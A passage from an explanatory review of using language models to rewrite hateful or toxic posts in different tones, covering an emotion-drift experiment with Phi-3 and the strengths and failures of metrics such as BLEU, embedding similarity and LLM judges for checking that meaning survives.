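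Examples in the prompt can also lead the model to change a post's meaning. In one of the three, the original condemns a whole religion as evil, but the sample rewrite blames only "some Muslims" who misinterpret their scriptures, even though the prompt forbids changing the meaning. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of change when it turned "the islamic menace" into "certain extremist interpretations of Islam", a different claim that is much easier to defend. The examples may not be the only cause, because GPT-3.5 sometimes drew this distinction without them.

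More recent systems choose the examples in their prompts to suit the post. The system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) finds the three most similar toxic sentences in the same language and shows the model how people rewrote them. Its instructions have four steps: identify the toxic elements, work out the sentence's content, rewrite it in neutral words, and check that the result isn't toxic, though not that it keeps the original content.

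Examples seem to help less with the filter's job of detecting hate speech. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that no few-shot prompt the team tried for this task did better than plain instructions. For rewriting, the best reason to include examples is probably that they show the model which changes are acceptable, which the instruction "keep the meaning" doesn't specify. Hasan and colleagues used Phi-3, a fairly small Microsoft model, for their rewriting and gave it no examples, so their results depend heavily on what the model produces when told to be inspirational or funny.

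### One complaint in four styles

The table below rewrites the complaint "The bus didn't come again this morning and the idiots who run it won't answer my emails" in each of the four styles. The rewrites are constructed examples of what each style can be expected to do, not model output. Experiments have to test these expectations.

| Style | Constructed rewrite | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
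| Formal | The bus failed to arrive again this morning, and the operator has not replied to my emails. | Both claims and the complaint | The insult, most of the anger, and the hint in "won't" that the silence is deliberate | Nothing |
| Casual | Bus was a no-show again this morning and the clowns who run it still won't answer my emails. | Both claims, the annoyance and a milder insult | The word "idiots" | Slang |
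| Inspirational | The bus didn't come again this morning and I'm still waiting for a reply to my emails, but together we can build a service to be proud of. | Both claims | The insult, the anger and most of the blame | Hope, and an offer to help |
| Humorous | The bus has gone into witness protection again, and judging by my inbox, the people who run it went too. | The complaint, in outline | The insult, "this morning" and a plain statement of either claim | A joke, and doubt about how annoyed the writer is |

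The formal version looks the safest. People often write formal complaints, so a model has plenty of ready phrases that keep the claim and turn an insult into disapproval. What gets lost is mostly emotion. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o changed the formality of texts, it softened their sentiment in every subject area tested. The paper attributes this to formal English favouring politeness and distance and avoiding emotionally charged words. A formal rewrite will also tend to preserve a hateful claim in more polished language.

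Formal wording can also make a joke sound serious. In one example from a 2023 study of rewriting, someone joked, "For that much money I'd smack my grandmother." In the formal version, the writer was "inclined to commit the act of physical assault".

Hasan and colleagues describe the casual tone as conversational and relaxed, with simpler language and a friendly rhythm. This should keep more of the feeling, since slang and contractions carry more emotion than formal phrases. It may also keep some of the rudeness. "Clowns" is friendlier than "idiots", but it might still offend the people who run the bus. Roblox's rewording is close to this style, because it replaces banned words with phrases that players already use in chat. Sometimes a casual prompt changes very little. Liu and colleagues' model turned "The notion that wine has health benefits is not universally accepted" into "Wine's health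 benefits are a topic of debate", which is shorter but barely more casual.

The humorous style is the hardest to predict, because jokes usually exaggerate or state something the writer doesn't mean. One of Liu and colleagues' originals explains that modern drugs let people manage an HIV infection and live longer, although there is no cure. In the humorous version, the drugs turn HIV into "a minor annoyance" and people do "not die immediately... yet". A reader can't tell whether the writer, who never made the joke, thinks HIV is trivial. A humorous rewrite of a hateful post may also just turn explicit hate into implicit hate.

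### Adding hope without contradicting the writer

An inspirational rewrite can easily lose the complaint by making it hopeful. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a writer said that beetroot and kale did not appeal to them at all. The optimistic version described the writer as "open to trying new combinations like beetroot and kale".

Ziems, Li and colleagues proposed positive reframing, a stricter version of the task in which the rewrite may add a hopeful view but must not contradict the original (*Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, 2022). For "this was a bland dish," they suggest "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one." This still implies that the dish was poor but shifts attention to the writer's own cooking.

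They list six ways to do this. A rewrite can treat a setback as a chance to grow, point out that it will pass, replace negative words with neutral ones, emphasize the good in the situation, mention the writer's strengths, or express thanks. Online workers used these strategies to reframe tweets tagged #stressed, producing 8,349 rewrites for training and testing models.

Three people rated each of 50 rewrites from every system from 1 to 5. The best system, a trained model that was also told which strategy to use, averaged 4.23 for preserving meaning, 4.07 for positivity and 4.27 for fluency. The workers' own rewrites averaged 3.80, 3.82 and 4.18. GPT-3, which had five examples in its prompt and no special training, matched or beat the best system on positivity and fluency but scored only 3.73 for preserving meaning.

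The meaning scores look too high. Randomly chosen rewrites that people had written for other tweets still averaged 2.79, so a score of about 4 is less impressive than it sounds. Ziems and colleagues also count some rewrites as successes that seem doubtful. In one tweet, a person stressed about rent, bills and food wished somebody would give them $1,000. The model's version began "I need to learn how to manage my money better". The tweet was about not having enough money, but the rewrite implies the shortage is the writer's fault.

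Of 100 outputs the team read from the best system, 26 barely changed the original and nine contradicted it. For example, "This math class is impossible to pass" became "This math class is hard, but I know I can pass it". Another six contradicted themselves, and two added made-up details, such as a good night's sleep in a rewrite of a post about nosebleeds in the bath. In *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024) later rewarded models during training for preserving content as well as for being positive, and ranked several candidate rewrites before choosing one.

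This research is about people describing their own stress, and Ziems and colleagues removed tweets that a classifier confidently flagged as offensive. Most of the six strategies make little sense for a post that attacks somebody else. Replacing negative words with neutral ones still applies, but recalling the writer's strengths or giving thanks does not. An uplifting version of the post about immigrant tenants could promise landlords a bright future without immigrants, which would be just as hateful. Ziems and colleagues warn that people might use their data to hide hateful text from detectors.

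### Why the preceding conversation matters

Rewriting in any of the four styles is harder when the model sees only the post and not what it replies to. In *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how much the earlier text helps. They prompted GPT-3.5 and an open model, GPT-NeoX, to change the formality, toxicity or sentiment of a text, with and without the previous turn of the conversation or the three previous sentences of the document. As a control, they also tried context taken at random from elsewhere in their data.

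Online workers then compared rewrites made with and without the real context for 290 texts, with three workers judging each pair. For toxic texts, they found the rewrite made with the real context more natural and fitting in about 50% of cases and the other rewrite in about 20%, with the rest tied. The split was about 50% to 30% for formality and about 35% to 30% for sentiment, a difference that could be due to chance. The workers also thought that context helped preserve the intended meaning. The study used a looser standard of statistical significance than usual (p < 0.1), but the gap for toxic texts is large.

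In the clearest example, one person asks what another would do in a zombie apocalypse, and the other swears and says they would kill themselves. When the prompt left out the question, GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer as "I am feeling overwhelmed and hopeless, so I'll die", turning a flippant reply into one that might make a reader call for help. When the prompt included the question, the model wrote "I'd rather not think about a zombie apocalypse."

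Yerukola and colleagues prefer the contextual version, and it is clearly better. It still isn't very faithful, because it leaves out the original's answer to the question. "I wouldn't stick around for that" would have kept the answer and most of the joke.

Context also gives a model more material to add. When the workers judged which rewrite better kept the events and people in the original, they had no significant preference, and Yerukola and colleagues note that contextual rewrites often add details. In one example from their data, a person complained of a sore throat and somebody replied with a crude sexual joke. The contextual rewrite of the joke was "I hope you feel better soon." This suits the conversation, but it adds a kind wish that the joke did not express.

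## An experiment with four styles on 30,000 posts

In April 2026, Hasan and colleagues published an experiment in which a language model rewrote about 30,000 posts in each of the four Notepad styles. They used a classifier to label the emotion of each post before and after rewriting. In every style, the label changed for more than half the posts. Hasan and colleagues concluded that rewriting can change the emotion of harmful comments "while preserving their semantic content". The evidence that the emotion changed is strong for the inspirational style and weaker for the formal one. They report no measurement of semantic content, so the study gives no evidence that it was preserved.

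### The posts, the rewriter and the classifier

Hasan and colleagues rewrote the posts with Phi-3-medium, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which they didn't train further for this task. They took the styles from Notepad's tone menu but didn't test Notepad itself, which ran on a GPT model according to Gizmodo's *AI Has Come for Sweet Innocent Notepad*. The model rewrote each post once in each style, and nobody could reject a rewrite.

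About half the posts came from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which used lists of words to find posts on Twitter and on Gab, a smaller social network. Three online workers then labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Of 20,148 posts, they judged 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal. They gave three different labels to each of the remaining 919. So about 40% of the posts with an agreed label were neither hateful nor offensive.

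The experiment probably included those normal posts. Hasan and colleagues used 15,383 HateXplain posts, exactly the size of the training portion on Hugging Face's *hatexplain* page, and they don't mention removing any. If the training portion has the usual mix of labels, people had considered about 6,000 of the softened posts harmless. Some of those labels are doubtful, though. Two researchers reviewed 597 posts on which a new classifier's output differed from the HateXplain labels for *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). They found problems with 335 of those labels, including "normal" labels on posts that demeaned people for their identity.

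The other 15,294 texts came from the Toxic Comment dataset, which contains comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. A comment has a given label if most of its annotators chose that label, according to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which distributes a copy of the dataset. The training set on Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* page has 159,571 comments, and Hasan and colleagues don't explain how they picked theirs. They most likely took the ones labelled toxic. That would fit the emotion results, in which 67% of these comments were classified as angry, compared with 42% of the HateXplain posts.

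The classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a model used more for analysing text than for writing it. It was trained on *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Hasan and colleagues used this classifier instead of Phi-3 because they wanted a detector that was independent of the rewriter. This was sensible, because a model might over-detect the emotion it had just been prompted to produce.

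They then merged the 27 emotions into six groups: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. These names are a little misleading. "Anger" includes annoyance and disapproval, "happiness" covers every positive label from love to approval, and "surprise" also covers confusion, curiosity and realization. A comment written in a puzzled tone can therefore count as surprise, and one that agrees with a hateful remark can count as happiness.

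### Measuring emotional drift

Moving from anger to disgust is a smaller change than moving from anger to happiness. To account for this, Hasan and colleagues placed each emotion on scales of valence, arousal and dominance, which psychologists often use. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) defines valence as how positive or negative an experience is, arousal as how calm or excited it is, and dominance as how much a person feels in control of the situation.

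*Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) gives everyday examples for the ends of each scale. Intense sadness and extreme anger have very low valence, and intense joy has very high valence. Deep sleep has very low arousal, and being very agitated has very high arousal. Feeling completely powerless is at the bottom of the dominance scale. Arousal and dominance are useful because valence can't separate the unpleasant emotions. Anger usually has higher arousal than sadness, and an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one.

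The numbers come from people's ratings of words. According to *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025), Bradley and Lang had people rate more than 1,000 English words from 1 to 9 on each scale and averaged the answers. Warriner and colleagues later did much the same for more than 13,000 words, and Hasan and colleagues cite those ratings. Other lists use different ranges, such as −1 to 1 in the one Mohammad describes in *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*.

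Suppose the emotion of post *i* has the coordinates (V, A, D) before rewriting and (V′, A′, D′) afterwards. Its emotion drift is the difference between them:

Δᵢ = (V′ᵢ − Vᵢ, A′ᵢ − Aᵢ, D′ᵢ − Dᵢ)

The Emotion Drift Index (EDI) is the average squared length of this drift over all N posts:

EDI = (1/N) × Σᵢ [(V′ᵢ − Vᵢ)² + (A′ᵢ − Aᵢ)² + (D′ᵢ − Dᵢ)²]

For a worked case, take a scale from −1 to 1 and put anger at (−0.7, 0.7, 0.2) and happiness at (0.8, 0.5, 0.5). These coordinates are illustrative and are not the study's own. A post that goes from anger to happiness rises by 1.5 in valence, falls by 0.2 in arousal and rises by 0.3 in dominance. Its squared drift is

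1.5² + (−0.2)² + 0.3² = 2.25 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 2.38

Nearly all of this comes from valence. If three out of four posts changed in this way and the fourth stayed angry, the EDI would be (3 × 2.38 + 0) / 4, or about 1.79.

Squaring removes the direction of the change. A post that goes from happiness to anger also adds 2.38, so a style that made a thousand angry posts happy would get the same score as one that made a thousand happy posts angry. A high EDI means that the emotions changed a lot, but checking whether they improved requires looking at the individual changes.

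The index also does not measure how strongly a post expresses its emotion. Every angry post has the same coordinates, whether the writer is furious or slightly irritated, so a rewrite that turns fury into irritation has a drift of zero. This gap is surprising because Hasan and colleagues state that one of their aims is to reduce emotional intensity. The formal version of the bus complaint, "the operator has not replied to my emails", has lost most of the writer's anger. A classifier might still detect disapproval, which belongs to the anger group, and the EDI would then show no change.

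### How often and how far the emotion moved

| Style | HateXplain, emotion changed | HateXplain, EDI | Toxic Comment, emotion changed | Toxic Comment, EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 57.6% | 1.01 | 57.4% | 1.12 |
| Casual | 59.9% | 1.00 | 65.7% | 1.24 |
| Inspirational | 62.7% | 1.40 | 76.4% | 1.82 |
| Humorous | 63.4% | 1.12 | 70.5% | 1.33 |

On the Toxic Comment texts, the styles rank in the same order on both measures, with the formal style producing the least change and the inspirational style the most. On HateXplain, the two rankings differ. The humorous style changed the most labels, but the inspirational style had a clearly higher EDI. The casual style changed slightly more labels than the formal one and had a marginally lower EDI, although a difference of 0.01 hardly matters.

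The two measures rank the styles differently because one only counts changes, while the EDI also includes their size. Posts that keep their label add nothing to the EDI, so dividing it by the share of changed posts gives the average squared drift among those posts. On HateXplain, this average is about 2.2 for the inspirational style and between 1.7 and 1.8 for the other three. The humorous style changed emotions a little more often, but the inspirational style moved them further, mostly because so many of its changes were from anger to happiness.

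### Where the angry posts went

Hasan and colleagues also published tables of how many posts moved from one emotion to another. Adding up the HateXplain tables gives the share of each emotion in the whole collection before and after rewriting.

| Emotion | Originals | Formal | Casual | Inspirational | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 6,529 | 3,758 | 3,203 | 310 | 1,994 |
| Happiness | 6,166 | 3,328 | 4,081 | 11,814 | 6,773 |
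| Surprise | 1,560 | 6,224 | 6,697 | 2,925 | 6,187 |
| Sadness | 817 | 1,779 | 1,157 | 325 | 374 |
| Disgust | 181 | 7 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| Fear | 130 | 287 | 214 | 9 | 53 |

The inspirational style nearly eliminated anger. It changed the emotion from anger to happiness in 5,146 of the 6,529 angry HateXplain posts and left only 207 angry. It made the same change in 8,814 of the 10,240 angry Toxic Comment texts.

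When Phi-3 followed the inspirational instruction, angry posts were also about as likely to come out happy as posts that were already happy. The figure was 79% for both groups on HateXplain and 86% for both on the Toxic Comment texts. Sad and surprised posts became happy somewhat less often, but still in most cases. The emotion of the result therefore depended mainly on the instruction and only slightly on the emotion of the original post. This goes well beyond softening, since a softened complaint should still sound less happy than a compliment.

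The formal style left 2,588 of the 6,529 angry HateXplain posts angry, or about 40%, and the share was about the same for the Toxic Comment texts. Another 2,044 of the angry HateXplain posts became surprised, and 943 became happy. Under the casual style, angry posts that changed also became surprised most often. Under the humorous style, most of the angry posts became happy (2,596) or surprised (2,563).

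The formal rewrites were probably labeled as surprise because the study had no category for text with little emotion. A formal tone seems unlikely to make writers sound astonished. The counts for the six emotions add up to the full number of posts in each dataset, so no post was counted as neutral, even though the classifier has a neutral label. Neutral is the most common label in GoEmotions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports it on 12,823 of the 36,308 training comments that have a single label. Flat formal sentences therefore had to be assigned one of the six emotions, and surprise, which includes confusion and curiosity, may have been the closest match.

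Neutral was not a possible result, so the results can't support the neutral part of one of the study's main conclusions, that rewriting often shifts negative emotions towards "more neutral or positive affective states". The inspirational style did shift emotions towards positive, but in the HateXplain collection the formal style reduced the number of happy posts from 6,166 to 3,328 and more than doubled the number of sad ones.

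Some of that sadness may come from refusals, since Phi-3 might have declined to rewrite some hateful posts. The tables contain one result for every post, so any refusals are included in the counts. In GoEmotions, "sorry" is the word most closely associated with remorse, which belongs to the sadness group, so a reply that began "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" could have been classified as a sad rewrite. A manual check of a few hundred outputs would have shown whether this happened.

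### Happy hate speech and other doubtful labels

Strangely, the classifier labeled 6,166 of the original HateXplain posts as happy, which is 40% of a collection that Hasan and colleagues use as an example of harmful text.

Some of these posts may be ordinary, friendly ones, since the HateXplain workers had labelled many posts normal. Others may be both hateful and cheerful. Someone who writes "Haha, glad they're finally leaving" about a family of refugees is expressing amusement and joy, which both count as happiness. The classifier would be correct to label such a post happy, but the label doesn't indicate whether the post hurts anyone. A rewrite labelled happy may therefore still be harmful.

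The rest are probably mistakes. Hasan and colleagues used Lowe's classifier, *roberta-base-go_emotions*. On its page, Lowe reports an F1 score of 0.45 across all 28 labels, 0.48 for anger and 0.24 for annoyance. At the usual threshold, the classifier found only 16% of the comments that people had labelled annoyed. Lowe suspects that ambiguous and mistaken labels in GoEmotions limit the classifier's performance.

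Merging the labels into groups helps because it no longer matters if the classifier confuses annoyance with anger. When Demszky and colleagues trained a similar model on the same six groups plus neutral, its F1 was 0.82 for joy, 0.61 for surprise and 0.57 for anger. People find the task hard too. Three or more raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments, but most comments had just three raters, so all of them had to agree.

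These scores are for Reddit comments like those in the training data, and the classifier may do worse on hate speech because that data contained so little of it. Demszky and colleagues removed comments containing the most offensive words. They also read the comments that mentioned identities and removed any they judged offensive towards an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. In HateXplain, by contrast, Mathew and colleagues found that three words, mostly slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts.

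The classifier labelled 904 of the 6,166 happy originals (15%) as angry after the formal rewrite, and about 14% of the angry originals as happy. Formal wording may have turned mockery into disapproval, much as it made the joke about smacking a grandmother sound like a threat. The classifier may also have mislabelled the original, the rewrite or both. It is hard to judge which explanation is right because Hasan and colleagues chose not to print harmful or offensive content.

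### What a plain paraphrase would have shown

An unreliable classifier makes emotions look less stable than they are. If it picked the right emotion group two times out of three, and its errors on the original and the rewrite were independent, both labels would be right for only four posts in nine. Even if no rewrite changed the emotion, between 44% and 56% of the posts would then seem to change, depending on how often two wrong labels matched. The formal style's figures, 57.6% and 57.4%, are barely above that range.

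This calculation overstates the problem, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on two similar texts, but the study gives no way to tell by how much. As a control, Phi-3 could have paraphrased every post without aiming for any style, and the classifier could have labelled the paraphrases. Comparing the share of labels that changed with the 57.6% for the formal style would help show how much of the effect was due to the style. If the paraphrases had changed 45% of the labels, for example, the style would be responsible for only a small part of the 57.6%.

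Comparisons between the styles are more trustworthy. All four used the same posts, rewriter and classifier, so an unreliable classifier can't easily explain why 2,588 angry HateXplain posts stayed angry in the formal style and only 207 did in the inspirational style. The pattern also holds in both datasets, one from social media and one from Wikipedia. This is good evidence that, for this model, the choice of style strongly affects the emotion a classifier detects, and that the inspirational style replaces anger with positive feeling far more often than the other three. Newer models may behave differently, since many are better than this small 2024 model at following instructions to preserve meaning.

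### Preserved emotion and preserved meaning

Hasan and colleagues use "preserved" in two senses, which may mislead a quick reader. In the results table, a post is preserved if the classifier gave the rewrite the same emotion as the original. By this measure, the formal style preserved 42.4% of the HateXplain posts. In the conclusion, "preserved" refers to meaning. A rewrite can be preserved in one sense and not the other. "The trains are a disgrace and I'm sick of them" might well have the same emotion as the complaint about the missing bus, but it would be useless as a rewrite. The formal version of the bus complaint could lose the anger label and still keep both claims.

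The study reports no evidence that the rewrites kept the posts' meaning. Hasan and colleagues told the model to keep it, but they give no similarity scores or human ratings of meaning, the usual ways to test this. The instruction alone isn't enough, as GPT-3.5 showed when it reversed a post's stance.

The size of the emotional change is a reason to doubt that the rewrites preserved the writers' stances. Anger is often part of what a complaint is meant to convey, particularly when the writer has been treated badly. Turning 5,146 angry posts into happy ones without changing anyone's stance would be remarkable, though it is possible, because a model can leave a complaint unchanged and add a hopeful clause after it, as in the constructed bus example. But the more cheerful the result, the more likely it is that the complaint has been weakened or removed. Without the texts or a measure of their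 content, readers can't tell whether complaints were more often kept intact or lost.

The study doesn't establish that the rewrites were less harmful either. It reports no toxicity scores for them and no reactions from readers. A changed emotion label is a poor substitute for either, partly because the classifier relies heavily on particular words. In GoEmotions, "stupid" and "dumb" are among the words most strongly associated with annoyance, and swear words are among those most strongly associated with anger. Deleting one such word could move a post out of the anger group without changing its claim about immigrants or women. An angry post rewritten as an uplifting one about a town without immigrants would count as a move from anger to happiness, the largest improvement in mood that the study recorded in more than a few posts.

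The opposite mistake is also possible. If Phi-3 removed a slur but kept the writer's annoyance about a broken promise, many moderators would consider that the best result available. But the share of changed labels and the EDI would both show no change, as they would for a word-for-word copy of the original.

### Prompting with an emotional target

Hasan and colleagues also describe a finer method, which they did not evaluate. The system would detect a post's emotion, choose target values for valence, arousal and dominance, and put these into a prompt with a few worked examples. It might instruct the model to raise valence, lower arousal and leave dominance unchanged, while keeping the meaning and the facts.

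This is more promising than a menu of tones because it separates being calm from being pleased. A system could lower the arousal of the bus complaint and leave its valence negative, so that the writer sounds calmer but just as dissatisfied: "The bus didn't come again this morning and I still haven't had an answer to my emails. I'm fed up with this." Hasan and colleagues' example also raises valence, which is the change most likely to turn a complaint into contentment. Neither setting would help much with the post about immigrant tenants.

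It is also unclear how accurately a model can hit such targets. A prompt could explain the numbers in everyday terms, as *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* does when it describes mild annoyance as moderately negative and being "alert but not excited" as neutral arousal. The EDI is unsuitable for checking the results because it measures how far the rewrite is from the original, not from the target. The six emotion groups are also too coarse, since a post that goes from fury to mild annoyance stays at the same point. To test the method, a classifier or people would need to score each text's valence, arousal and dominance directly.

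## How researchers measure whether the content survives

Having people compare a rewrite with the original post is the most trusted way to check whether the content survived, but it would have been expensive for the roughly 120,000 rewrites in the experiment with the four Notepad styles. Researchers therefore usually rely on similarity metrics and, increasingly, on LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate a rewrite. Both make mistakes that matter for softened text.

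### Counting shared words

Translation researchers developed BLEU to compare a program's translation with a human one. It measures how many of the words and phrases in one text also appear in the other. People who study style rewriting often have no human version to compare with, so they compare the rewrite with the original post. The formula is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where p₁ is the share of the rewrite's words that also appear in the original, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor b lowers the score of a rewrite that is shorter than the original.

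Suppose a tenant writes, "My idiot landlord never gave back my deposit." A faithful formal rewrite would be "The owner of the flat has failed to refund my deposit." A model might delete "never" along with "idiot" and produce "My landlord gave back my deposit," which reverses the meaning.

All six words of the reversed version appear in the original, as do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The part in brackets is 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.1, and its fourth root is 0.56. Because the reversed version has six words and the original has eight, b is 0.72, and the BLEU score is 0.40. The faithful version shares only "my deposit" with the original, so they have no three-word sequence in common and its BLEU score is zero.

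BLEU is misleading here because its formula doesn't account for which changes the prompt requested. Removing "idiot" lowers the score in the same way as removing "never", and a word-for-word copy, insult included, gets a perfect 1.

### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore gives partial credit for wording that is similar but not identical, such as "refund" and "gave back". A model computes an embedding for each token, taking the surrounding words into account. BERTScore then matches each token in the rewrite with the most similar token in the original and averages the similarities. It repeats this in the other direction, so that omissions lower the score, and combines the two averages.

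Another method computes one embedding for each whole text. If the two lists of numbers are u and v, each with d entries, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d) / (√(u₁² + … + u_d²) × √(v₁² + … + v_d²))

With only two numbers in each list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

An example from Laugier and colleagues shows why researchers wanted a better measure than BLEU. They asked five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences civilly. One sentence ended in "marxist idiots", which a worker changed to people who follow Karl Marx's doctrine. The rewrite is a reasonable paraphrase, but it scored 3.4 out of 100 on BLEU, while its cosine similarity was 65.3%.

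Another sentence mockingly congratulated somebody on being "the most incompetent buffoon ever elected". The worker rewrote it as "you could find out more about it." This removed the insult, but also the criticism, the reference to a politician and nearly all the meaning. Its BLEU score was 2.3, almost the same as the Marx paraphrase's. Its cosine similarity was 16.2%, below the 20% average between randomly picked civil comments and the toxic ones. Embedding similarity therefore distinguished a good rewrite from an empty one, which BLEU could not do.

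The buffoon example also shows that researchers need to check human rewrites before using them as a standard. Only 427 of the workers' 2,500 answers were usable, meaning that the worker had changed the sentence and had not marked it as impossible to rewrite.

### Missing a reversed fact

Embeddings are better at detecting a change of topic than a change from true to false. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this to the usual definition of similarity, which depends mainly on topic, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar because both are about the colour of a horse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

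Some software uses cosine similarity as a safety check, approving a rewritten instruction if its score against the original is above a threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one such check on 56 instructions whose meaning had changed, and it approved all of them. One original instruction told doctors to withhold a trial drug from patients with chest tightness. The version that changed "withhold" to "administer" still scored 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.60. The check was also particularly bad at detecting a change from "must" to "should", which a polite rewrite might easily make.

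In Frias's tests, embeddings registered reversals of meaning, but changes in wording had a larger effect. Frias first compared small edits that reversed an instruction with faithful versions in new words. The reversal's embedding was closer to the original's in all 180 comparisons, but the reversals also shared far more words with the original. When Frias compared reversals and faithful versions with similar amounts of shared wording, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

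These tests were small, with ten pairs of texts for each combination of meaning and wording, and they used instructions instead of social media posts. The same difficulty should still arise with softened posts, because a model can't make an angry post formal or inspirational without changing many of its words.

### Multiplying three scores

Researchers who compare detoxification systems combine their measurements of style, content and fluency. TextDetox, a series of competitions for such systems, ranks entries mainly by a joint score:

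J = (1/n) × Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an original text, yᵢ is its rewrite and n is the number of texts. STA is style transfer accuracy, usually a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic. SIM is similarity and FL is fluency. All three scores range from 0 to 1. The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
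|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and faithful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Polite but empty | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Faithful but still insulting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |

J for this set is the average of the three products, or 0.35. The empty rewrite's three scores average 0.67, but their product is only 0.16 because one low score pulls down the whole product.

Multiplying the scores for each text before averaging also matters. If a system copied half its inputs unchanged and answered the other half with "Have a nice day," its average STA and average SIM might both be about 0.5, even though none of its rewrites was both polite and faithful. Its J would be close to zero. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) surveyed 23 earlier papers to see which qualities they measured and whether they combined the scores in this way. The IBM team that built the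 first neural system for rewriting offensive posts measured all three qualities automatically but did not combine the scores.

J is only as reliable as the scores it combines. "My landlord gave back my deposit" would probably get a high score because it is polite, fluent and close to the original wording. A single number also doesn't show why a rewrite failed. The table's empty rewrite and its insulting one have the same product, but they would cause quite different problems on a website.

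Scores from different years aren't always comparable either, because researchers have changed the definitions. In 2024, the competition measured fluency with chrF, which counts short sequences of characters that a rewrite shares with a human version. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes a later formula for SIM that gives 40% of the weight to similarity to the original and 60% to similarity to a human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared the older joint score with two newer versions in nine languages, and the older one agreed least with people's ratings in all nine. One reason is that chrF barely correlated with people's fluency ratings in five of the languages, including English.

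### Separating wording from content

Researchers test a metric by correlating its scores with people's ratings of the same rewrites. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship. A negative correlation means that the metric tends to give higher scores to rewrites that people rate lower.

Similarity metrics often do well on this test. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) found average correlations of 0.57 for BLEU and 0.69 for BERTScore across five datasets of ordinary system outputs. They suspected that the choice of material had inflated these correlations. In ordinary outputs, successful rewrites may happen to stay closer to the original wording than bad ones do, so a metric that measures only wording would seem to measure content.

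They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites in which similar wording was no longer a sign that the content had survived. Each original sentence had one rewrite that changed the style heavily but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original style and wording but contained a deliberate error. One original was a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president. In the faithful rewrite, the "Great Presidents" strengthened their ties over lunch, while in the other the Chinese president enjoyed lunch with the Brazilian first lady.

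Three people rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved content unrelated to the requested style. The set covers six kinds of rewriting and includes 50 detoxified sentences that Pauli and colleagues wrote by hand from ParaDetox originals. On those 50, BLEU correlated at −0.45 with the human ratings, so it tended to score rewrites with errors higher. BERTScore's correlation was −0.07, not significantly different from zero. BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings of how well sentences match, had a correlation of 0.45.

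The best result, 0.72, came from prompting a Llama 3 model to act as the judge. The prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5 and named the requested style, to indicate that some changes were intentional. The paper describes the judge as a 70-billion-parameter model, but its appendix lists an 8-billion-parameter version. This matters for repeating the experiment because the smaller model needs much less computing power.

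BLEU's negative correlation partly reflects how Pauli and colleagues designed the test. They paired faithful content with new wording and wrong content with old wording, the same combination that made every embedding model look bad in Frias's first comparison. The test is therefore good evidence that BLEU scores depend on wording, but a poor estimate of how often BLEU would score the wrong rewrite higher in practice, which would depend on how freely the system rewords. BLEU might work tolerably for a system that only deletes swear words, and much worse for one that makes posts inspirational.

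Pauli and colleagues also propose a way to take the requested style into account without asking a model for a rating. A language model estimates how probable each token of the rewrite would be under three instructions: change the style, paraphrase the original, or repeat it. The score is

C = (1/n) × Σᵢ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

where n is the number of tokens in the rewrite. A polite word may be improbable in a repetition but likely in a polite rewrite, so it does little damage to the score. "First lady" should be improbable under all three instructions, since the original mentions no such person. On the detoxified sentences, this method had a correlation of 0.49, slightly higher than BLEURT but well below the prompted judge.

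### Why the comparisons disagree

The table shows these results beside those of Mukherjee and colleagues, who compared metrics with people's ratings of detoxified English and Hindi text. The rewrites came from GPT-3.5, two small open models and some older trained systems. All figures are correlations between metric scores and human ratings of content preservation. The two studies used different Llama prompts and possibly different models.

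| Metric | Ordinary outputs, average of five datasets (Pauli and colleagues) | 50 constructed detoxified sentences (Pauli and colleagues) | English detoxification (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Hindi detoxification (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.45 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
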